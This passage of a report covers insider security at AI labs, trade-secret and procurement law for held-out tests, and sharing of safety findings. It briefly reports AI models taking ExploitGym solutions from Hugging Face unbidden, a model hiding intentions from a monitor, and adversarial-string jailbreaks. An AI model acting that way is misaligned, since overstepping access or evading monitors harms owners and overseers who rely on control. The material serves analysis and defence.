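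In an exit interview, the company can remind a departing employee which projects remain confidential, ask about work files on personal accounts, and get a signed statement that they have returned everything. This helps honest people who have forgotten an old backup. It won't stop a thief from lying, but a false signed statement would be useful evidence later.

The new employer also needs controls, because a stolen file can contaminate its models and lead to a lawsuit. It can forbid interviewers from asking for work samples from a candidate's current job, and have recruits confirm in writing that they are bringing nothing with them. For the first few months, it can also keep a former red-teamer off any project that targets the previous employer's models, though knowledge of those models may be part of the reason for hiring the person. METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references, which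 may reveal past misconduct but can't show what a candidate remembers.

### How well the controls work

No AI lab or evaluator is publicly known to have measured how many leaks its insider controls prevent, or what share of attempts they catch. Security teams in other industries also struggle to measure this, because a leak that never happened leaves no record and successful thefts may go undetected. The CERT finding about the last 30 days is similarly limited to people who were caught. Companies may catch more thefts in that period because they look harder at people who are leaving.

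The publicly known detection times are discouraging. METR took about three weeks to notice that its stolen key was being misused. OpenAI alleges that an employee sent files to personal accounts in early June, which OpenAI discovered only after Apple sued it in July.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer went unnoticed for about a year and a half. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal cloud account in May 2022. According to US prosecutors, he pasted the contents into the notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google has one of the world's largest security teams, but its monitoring missed more than a thousand files. The company noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

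These cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many thefts remain undiscovered. A lab could estimate the rate by asking 20 trusted employees to smuggle out a fake answer key, without warning the security team, and counting how many were caught. If the team caught 12, the true rate would probably lie between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but still better than the current evidence. METR could also publish yearly totals from its log of slips, which would show whether the training helps with ordinary carelessness.

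### What compartments cost

Safety researchers often need to see each other's results. One team may discover that a model can hide its intentions from a certain monitor while another is relying on that monitor to approve a release. If 60 researchers can all talk to each other, 1,770 pairs might make such a connection. If the company splits them into six compartments of ten, a person who leaves takes about a sixth as much knowledge, but only 270 pairs, or about 15%, can still talk.

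Under the need-to-know rule in its *Information Hazard Policy*, the AI company Conjecture tells staff not to share information with colleagues who don't need it. People on secret projects may generally reveal that they work on one, but nothing more. Such a rule is easy to follow but hard to apply well, because somebody has to judge in advance who could use a piece of information and may overlook a researcher who could have helped.

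OpenAI at first compartmentalized information so strictly that some staff found it almost impossible to work. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Maginative reports that the company later refined the system.

Outside evaluators face the same barriers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits. A competitor who learned a model's architecture, or design, could copy it. But architecture also matters for safety, because it can determine whether a model writes out its reasoning in a form that people can check.

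Evaluators with good access may still be unable to show outsiders their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that it had omitted information and whether its conclusions depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it, so other scientists could have helped most with that evidence.

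### Leak investigations and dissent

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source that month, OpenAI's security staff asked three of the company's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats to disappear. About a week later the company fired the three in separate meetings at the same hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

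The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, of passing information to the press. Greenblatt denies it. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's side of the inquiry, says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details.

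Wang gives a different account in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. If this is accurate, a basic control was partly at fault, since an access review like METR's should have ended her access months earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

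The disappearing messages made the truth harder to establish. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is reasonable because they limit what a stolen phone reveals. But they also removed the evidence that could have cleared him, and an investigator can't tell whether a deleted message was a leak or something harmless. An approved channel that keeps records would have protected both sides.

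The researchers had also been criticising the company from within, arguing that OpenAI and its competitors should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. They wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

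Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints OpenAI's full reply, which says the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It promises to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and argues that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what the breach was, and companies often have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

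There is also a good safety argument for tighter security. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused", but worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If one lab finds a design that makes models stronger and harder to oversee, a leak could lead its competitors to copy it. Controls on insiders can also make openness possible. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR's team except in a few listed categories, and it would probably have let in fewer outsiders if it couldn't restrict what they saw.

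That argument justifies the controls, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether raising a concern is safe. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for their criticism would have strong reasons to deny it. OpenAI's staff therefore can't learn much from its denial, even if it is true. Whistleblower laws may protect some of what staff tell a regulator, but a researcher who works with an outside evaluator every day needs to know what the company itself allows.

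*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess". A written rule could list approved contacts and channels, and subjects to avoid. Employees could check it before sending a message, and an investigator who accused someone of a breach would have to identify which part of the rule they had broken.

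## What trade-secret and procurement law can deter

A company can dismiss an employee it suspects of leaking. It can also sue former employees and competitors, and prosecutors can sometimes charge them. The main US civil law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. No lab or evaluator is publicly known to have used it over AI test questions, so judges have not yet decided how it applies to a held-out test or to red-team results. The nearest guidance comes from disputes over model code and leaked professional exams.

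### What qualifies as a trade secret

To win under the act, an owner must prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage. A trade secret must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't generally know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

A held-out test fits this definition well because a rival could profit by training on it, and the test loses most of its value once everyone has seen it. Sharing it with a sponsor or reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential doesn't end its protection. A test with public questions can still have a secret answer key.

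A working attack on a rival's model also has value while few people know it, but much less after the developer fixes the weakness. Records of failed attacks may also be trade secrets, as a form of negative know-how, which Apple claims in its suit against OpenAI.

Warnings about a model are harder to classify. If a lab spent a year learning how to detect deception in its models, competitors would benefit from getting the result without doing the work. But if the lab hides a finding only because customers would leave, its loss would come from buyers learning the truth, and a defendant could argue that the act doesn't protect that kind of value. When xAI sued OpenAI, it listed safety-tuning protocols and confidential performance metrics as trade secrets alongside its source code, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade-secret litigator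 Sarah Tishler. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether they qualified.

The "reasonable" measures that trade-secret law requires don't have to be perfect. xAI cited signed confidentiality agreements, multi-factor logins, limits on who could open its code, and monitoring of unusual downloads. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that in the criminal trial of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, the defence argued that many of the files had been open to a wide range of Google staff and contractors. The jury still convicted him. METR's access rules would probably meet this standard easily. Anthropic would have had more trouble with its draft post about Claude Mythos, because it had left the post in a public data store.

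### Secrets typed into a public AI tool

Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI without a lawyer in July 2025, alleging that it had turned her "protocols and frameworks" for AI systems into products such as ChatGPT Agent. Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected her trade-secret claim in his January 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, reasoning that she had developed the material by talking to ChatGPT and so had voluntarily given it to a company with no duty to keep it confidential.

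Trinidad replied that under OpenAI's terms she owned whatever ChatGPT produced for her. Tigar answered that owning information doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were an unfair contract she'd had no chance to negotiate, but he held that she had disclosed her ideas whether or not the contract was enforceable.

Evaluators routinely send questions to the owners of closed models, which could put a test's secrecy in dispute. If a researcher once ran a held-out test through a personal ChatGPT account, someone who later stole the file from the evaluator could argue that the test was no longer secret. Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* warns that one employee's use of a personal account could undermine a whole claim, and predicts that defendants will start asking for prompt histories and account types.

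The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Tigar didn't consider business accounts with negotiated confidentiality terms. His reasoning suggests that those terms would change the outcome. A zero-data-retention agreement may not be enough, since it limits what the model's owner stores but doesn't necessarily oblige its staff to keep what they see confidential. An evaluator should also ask for a confidentiality clause.

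### What counts as misappropriation

A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent, if they know or have reason to know that it came from a theft or a broken promise. Improper means include bribery, hacking and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A lab's red-teamers therefore do nothing wrong if their own testing finds an attack that a competitor has on file.

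Trade-secret law may restrict large-scale automated copying even when the information is public. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A US appeals court held that anyone could look up a quote, but that collecting more than any human could might still be improper. In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler applies the case to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and says that courts haven't settled the question. The same reasoning could cover a developer who works out a hidden answer key by submitting hundreds of slightly different answer sheets, even though the evaluator freely gave out each score.

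Because liability can depend on whether a company knew it had stolen material, an owner who discovers a leak should write to any company that might have the file. A lab that trains on the test after receiving the letter can no longer say it didn't know the test was stolen.

AI agents make it harder to decide whether a company knowingly acquired a trade secret. When OpenAI's models took ExploitGym solutions from Hugging Face in July, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A company in that position could argue that it never chose to acquire anything. That argument would fail if the company discovered the theft, kept the solutions and trained on them, because it would then be using material it knew came from a break-in. No court has ruled on such a case.

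### Remedies, and the right to change jobs

A judge can order a defendant to stop using a secret and to return it. The owner can also recover its losses plus any profit the defendant made beyond those losses, or a reasonable licence fee instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can award up to twice that amount in additional damages and order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary cases, the court can order officials to seize the stolen material without warning the defendant. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

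Damages for a stolen test could be modest. At the earlier figure of $4,000 of expert time per problem, replacing 300 mathematics problems would cost

300 × $4,000 = $1.2 million.

Adding the maximum extra damages for wilful theft brings the total to $3.6 million. The thief's profits might be much larger, but to recover them the owner would have to show that customers bought the thief's model because of its score on that test.

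Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't forbid someone from taking a new job. The judge can place conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. The judge's order also can't conflict with a state law that bars restrictions on practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. California voids employee non-compete agreements, and since January 2024 it has let employees sue over them even if they signed in another state.

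California's courts also refuse to presume that someone will inevitably use a former employer's secrets in a similar job. This approach helped Apple in *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), when it was accused of misusing what newly hired engineers knew. A red-teamer in San Francisco who remembers the weaknesses in a lab's model can therefore start work at a competitor immediately. The former employer has a claim only if the red-teamer discloses or uses a secret.

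### xAI's suit against its former engineer

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had helped train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud, and breaking California's computer-access law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's account that Li sold about $7 million of company shares in July, copied confidential files on the day of his last sale, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says it noticed the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs. It also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present, but that he had changed the password of an account containing the files.

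Li denies wrongdoing. According to his court filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. He has invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Judge Rita Lin allowed him to do so question by question.

The court acted against Li within five days. Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for a forensic search of up to 14 days. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession, which gave xAI some control over how long he stayed out of work in his field. Li's lawyer had accepted that some order would follow, so the case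 did not test how far a California judge could go.

OpenAI withdrew its job offer. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reported in June that xAI's civil case against Li was still open.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lured away eight engineers and executives to get xAI's secrets. Two of them had allegedly copied source code while exchanging encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI might have a claim against a couple of its former employees but had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*, 2026). Several people leaving for the same competitor, even with stolen files, didn't show that the competitor had encouraged the theft or used the files.

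xAI's quick success against Li had weakened its case. Since the order kept him out of OpenAI, xAI could not plausibly say that he had used its code there.

xAI then asked for six months to look for more evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused because xAI should have investigated the facts before suing. The final version of the complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly revealed xAI's training methods. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. She found that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that a slide marked "confidential" would not have told OpenAI's engineers that they were looking at xAI's trade secrets. Even if Li had revealed some, OpenAI had only passively received them, and she ruled that acquiring a secret requires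 active conduct.

Employers need a rule like this, or they could be sued over anything a candidate blurted out. But it leaves a gap in protection for red-team results. A candidate who describes an unfixed attack on a former employer's model has disclosed a secret, but the interviewers probably aren't liable until somebody uses it. The former employer may never find out whether anyone did, because the court won't let it demand the interviewers' notes without evidence of use.

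OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. The judge refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though they fell short, weren't "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). A company with a weak but honest case can therefore sue without much fear of paying the other side's legal fees, while the company it sues may spend more than a million dollars to win.

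### Proving use inside a trained model

If xAI had shown that its code reached OpenAI, it would still have had to show that OpenAI used it. A rival that steals a customer list calls the customers, but training a model on stolen material leaves no such visible sign, and even the model's developers usually can't trace an ability back to particular data.

Courts accept indirect evidence of copying. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an order against a start-up founded by its former staff after an expert testified that nobody could have built the start-up's technology independently in the ten weeks it had taken. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. In a case about design software, Autodesk relied on bugs that appeared in both companies' products.

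An AI developer's rapid progress is weak evidence of theft, because scores can rise quickly without it. Shared errors are much stronger evidence that a test was stolen. An owner who planted wrong answers in the test beforehand can check whether a model repeats them before any court grants access to the developer's files. This may make theft of such a test easier to prove than theft of training code.

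Tishler also describes an experiment that may help owners look for copied text. Researchers fine-tuned commercial models on a harmless task, expanding plot summaries into prose, and the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. Before this training, most had reproduced almost nothing. An owner could try the same on a suspect model that customers can fine-tune. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, though, so the method may miss a test that appeared only once.

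Red-team results are the hardest material to trace. If a lab used a rival's list of successful attacks to make its own model safer, the model would refuse more attacks, just as it would if the lab had done thorough testing of its own.

### Other countries

Laws elsewhere define trade secrets in much the same way. They differ more in what an employer can forbid and in how a court punishes theft.

| | Can an employer bar a move to a rival? | Damages for deliberate theft | Prison for the theft |
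| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | Not in California; many other states allow reasonable limits | Up to three times the loss | Up to 10 years |
| UK | Yes, if the limit is reasonable | Usually the loss or the gain | No general offence; up to 14 years if done for a foreign power |
| EU | Depends on the country | EU rules require compensation, not punishment | Depends on the country |
| China | Up to two years, with pay, for senior staff and others who know secrets | Up to five times the loss | Up to 10 years |

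In London, a lab can use a non-compete to temporarily keep a departing red-teamer from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff. A year is long enough for many attacks to go out of date, but the non-compete also bars researchers who have done nothing wrong from working in the field during that time.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets covers goods that "significantly" benefit from a stolen secret. A lab might try to use this against a model trained on its test data, but a court would have to accept that a model counts as goods.

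China's evidence rule could help most with the problem xAI faced. Since 2019, a trade-secret owner can require the defendant to disprove the theft if the owner gives preliminary evidence that it protected the secret, that the defendant had access to it, and that the defendant is using something substantially the same. A foreign lab would still have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against a Chinese company.

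### Prosecution

A US prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, meant to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew that the owner would be harmed. A convicted company can be fined $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

Ding's case shows how much smaller the actual punishment can be. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (stealing to benefit a foreign government). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervision. The sentencing guidelines had suggested zero to six months,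 which Chhabria thought too low for what he called "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Former Google engineer Ding must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for AI trade-secret theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the US State Department sanctioned his business network in October. Hess (2026) reports five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions may do more than Ding's sentence to discourage companies from backing an engineer with stolen files.

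Other trade-secret defendants have received longer terms:

| Defendant | What they took | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI chip and data-centre designs | 12 months less a day |
| Klaus Pflugbeil | An electric-vehicle company's secrets | 24 months |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | 46 months |
| Xiaorong You | Formulas for coatings | 168 months |

The Gong and You cases aren't directly comparable. Gong pleaded guilty to a single count, according to *Bay Area man sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, but the technology had military uses. You's convictions included economic espionage and wire fraud. Federal guidelines also tie sentences for theft largely to the money lost, and a secret that nobody has sold is hard to price. A thief who took a held-out test could argue that its value is hard to establish,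 and might get a short sentence even if the test had guided a decision about whether a model was safe to release.

### Secret exam questions

Professional examiners have dealt with leaked questions for decades, and they have often relied on copyright instead of trade-secret law. They register their tests because US law generally requires the owner of an American work to register it before suing. Tigar dismissed Trinidad's copyright claim, too, because of this requirement.

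Copyright registration normally requires depositing a copy that the public can inspect, which would reveal a secret test. The US Copyright Office therefore has a special procedure for "secure tests". An official examines the full test and returns it, and the Office keeps only a copy with most of the content blacked out. To qualify, a test must not be on sale, and test-takers must be supervised and may not keep copies.

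The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the multiple-choice part of the exam for US lawyers, used these registrations against a test-preparation firm. The Conference reuses some questions to compare scores across years. The firm, Multistate Legal Studies, sold practice questions as PMBR. In 1982 an appeals court rejected its challenge to the blacked-out deposits. In 2006 a federal judge in Philadelphia found that PMBR had copied more than 100 questions after its staff sat the exam, and ordered it to pay nearly $12 million.

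The judge could compare PMBR's practice questions with the real exam questions, so nobody had to prove that its staff had taken an exam paper, and copying from memory was no defence. An evaluator could make the same comparison if a rival's published training set contained the evaluator's questions, but most labs keep their training data private.

Copyright protects the wording of a question but not the idea behind it. Someone who steals a test and rewords it may escape copyright liability if little of the original expression survives, and in Singh's experiment rewording barely reduced the benefit of training on a test. A short numerical answer isn't protected at all. A lab might also argue that training on a test is fair use. Two California judges accepted fair-use defences from AI companies in 2025, but on evidence that the models didn't reproduce the authors' books. Test owners have a stronger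 argument against fair use than novelists do, because training a model on a secret test defeats the test's purpose.

It is also unclear whether an AI benchmark could qualify as a secure test. Running a test through an ordinary API leaves copies with the model's owner, while running it inside a secure enclave is much closer to an exam where candidates hand back the paper.

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool engineering student who obtained an exam paper before the exam was acquitted of stealing the information in it, because English criminal law did not treat confidential information as property that could be stolen. A student today might face hacking or fraud charges, depending on how they got the questions.

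### Public contracts

A government that buys AI models may test the bidders' products, and a bidder that saw the test or its rivals' results would have an unfair advantage. In the US, the Procurement Integrity Act (41 U.S.C. §§ 2101–2107) prohibits anyone from knowingly obtaining two kinds of information without permission before the contract is awarded. The first is bid and proposal information, which includes a competitor's prices and the technical methods it has marked as proprietary. The second is source-selection information, which includes the government's plan for evaluating the bids, its technical evaluations and its rankings.

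If an agency writes a secret test to choose between models, the test would normally be part of its evaluation plan, and each model's results part of its technical evaluations. Someone who trades this information for money, or uses it to gain a competitive advantage, faces up to five years in prison. Civil penalties, before adjustment for inflation, reach $50,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, plus twice any payment involved. The agency can also cancel the purchase or exclude the bidder.

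Losing contracts can cost a company far more than fines. In 2003 the US Air Force found that Boeing, which had hired a former Lockheed Martin engineer, had thousands of pages of documents belonging to Lockheed, its competitor for rocket launches. The Air Force took about $1 billion of launches away from Boeing and suspended three of its units from new government work for 20 months. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this and another procurement scandal. A lab that sells to the Pentagon therefore has reason to check what new hires bring from their previous employers.

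Agencies also have to check their contractors for conflicts of interest, under rules long found in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The government has been rewriting that regulation since 2025, so the numbering may change. If a firm has seen a competitor's confidential information through its government work, the agency must remove or reduce the advantage, for example with an information barrier, or exclude the firm from bidding. A contractor that evaluates other companies' products has to agree to protect their data and use it only for the evaluation.

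Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta, builds tests for AI models with a US government centre. If Scale's tests decided who won a federal contract, the agency would have to consider whether Meta could learn the questions and whether Scale could judge Meta's rivals fairly. An information barrier might address the first concern but not the second, because it wouldn't change what Scale's owners stand to gain.

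These rules leave large gaps. The ban on obtaining bid information ends when the government awards the contract. The classified review of Grok would count as source-selection information only if it was part of choosing between bids, but press accounts describe it as a security review. Many AI purchases also bypass the ordinary procurement system. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon deal in 2025 was a prototype agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't cover such agreements, and the Procurement Integrity Act probably doesn't either. Agencies could write similar protections into them. In the EU, a public body may exclude a bidder that tried to obtain confidential information giving it an undue advantage.

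### How much the law deters

Companies are filing more trade-secret suits. Tishler cites a count of 1,552 new federal cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before and the most since the act took effect. She notes that the only study to test whether California's ban on non-competes drives lawsuits there, as is widely assumed, found that the link faded after allowing for the state's population. Schliep (2026) reports lawyers' view that AI companies have turned to these suits because they are competing fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology.

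Defendants say some of these suits are meant to intimidate. OpenAI called xAI's case part of a "campaign of harassment" by Elon Musk, and described the request for a six-month pause as an attempt to "bully" former employees. xAI replied that it had evidence of employees taking confidential information (Clough 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*). Both could be right, since a company can have a real grievance against two people and still gain by frightening others. An engineer who has taken nothing may decide not to change jobs after watching a former colleague lose an offer.

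The speed of legal action matters most for test data. A judge restricted Li five days after xAI sued, but other cases have moved more slowly. xAI's case against OpenAI failed after nine months, before either side had to hand over documents, and Scale AI's suit against Mercor had no public ruling after eight months. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload. ARC Prize replaces its test about once a year, so a developer could train on a stolen copy, advertise the score and see the test retired before any trial.

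The law is therefore most likely to deter an employee who leaves a record, because a court can act quickly against a named person whose downloads appear in a log. It is a much weaker deterrent to a company that asks no questions about what its recruits know. It does little to deter buyers abroad or a gang such as Lapsus$, which sells files anonymously. Tishler said it would be very hard to address Chinese companies' copying of American models through a US court.

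Evaluators can close some of these gaps by contract. They could require each lab to promise not to train on their questions, to agree in advance on a realistic sum to pay if it does, and to let an independent auditor search its training data for the test. The evaluator would then only have to prove that the lab broke its promise, not that the test was a trade secret or that anyone had stolen it.

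## Sharing, withholding and reporting safety findings

A lab that finds a way past its own model's safeguards may also have found a way past its competitors'. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. A lab that kept such an attack secret would leave its rivals' users exposed.

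Sharing also makes it more likely that a lab learns of a flaw in time. Suppose that six labs' models have the same weakness, and each lab has a 30% chance of finding it within three months. If they all tell each other what they find, the chance that every lab hears of it rises from well under 1% to

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

The real gain is smaller, because labs that use similar methods tend to find and miss the same things.

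### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for telling competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to exchange safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

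- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and information about who is behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not among them, and neither is any start-up. If the National Security Agency was right about Grok's security problems, SpaceXAI is the developer with the most to learn from the group. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would test sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

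Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, which include improving their own safeguards, designing safety tests and generating training examples that close a known gap. They may not, for example, quote a rival's red-team results in a sales meeting. But the people who read those results will still know where the rival's model is weak, just as a former employee would.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets of prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it names none of them and doesn't say how many warnings members have sent or how long a fix usually takes. Publishing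 yearly totals would not give attackers any useful information.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can apparently withhold a finding without breaking any promise. Because the Forum hasn't published the agreement, outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that misuses another's information. They also can't judge how well the Forum protects its collection of jailbreaks, which would be worth more to a thief than any single lab's list.

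### The antitrust worry

Competitors who talk to each other about unreleased products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Sending a rival the text of a jailbreak does not restrict competition. The harder cases involve discussion of model capabilities, release timing and the pace of development, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the competitive line. The Forum's third category is close to that line. A warning that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen also reveals to a competitor how capable the model is, and perhaps that a launch is near.

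There is some evidence that the worry stops useful conversations. American labs accuse Chinese ones of using distillation on a large scale to copy their models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. This fits an April report in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

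Besides lawyers, commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Even the Just Security article, whose authors helped develop a bill on the subject, concedes this. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

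#### The September lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of more capable models so that safety work could catch up. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let labs discuss it. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

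*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own but object to rivals doing so together. They trace the plan to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That statement asked governments to support a global effort, so it is weak evidence of a private agreement. Replying favourably to an essay also falls far short of agreeing on a timetable.

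xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI doesn't challenge the sharing of safety findings, but it could still discourage it. OpenAI spent more than a million dollars on legal fees to defeat the case. A company lawyer could easily cite that expense as a reason for a researcher not to call a counterpart at another lab.

#### What the experts advise

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether labs that coordinate a slowdown need special legal protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted government guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by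 arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

The Chamber doesn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so we can't tell how many people "most" refers to. The question was also about slowing down, which is harder to defend than sharing a vulnerability. If these experts think ordinary law can handle slowing down, it can probably handle sharing vulnerabilities too.

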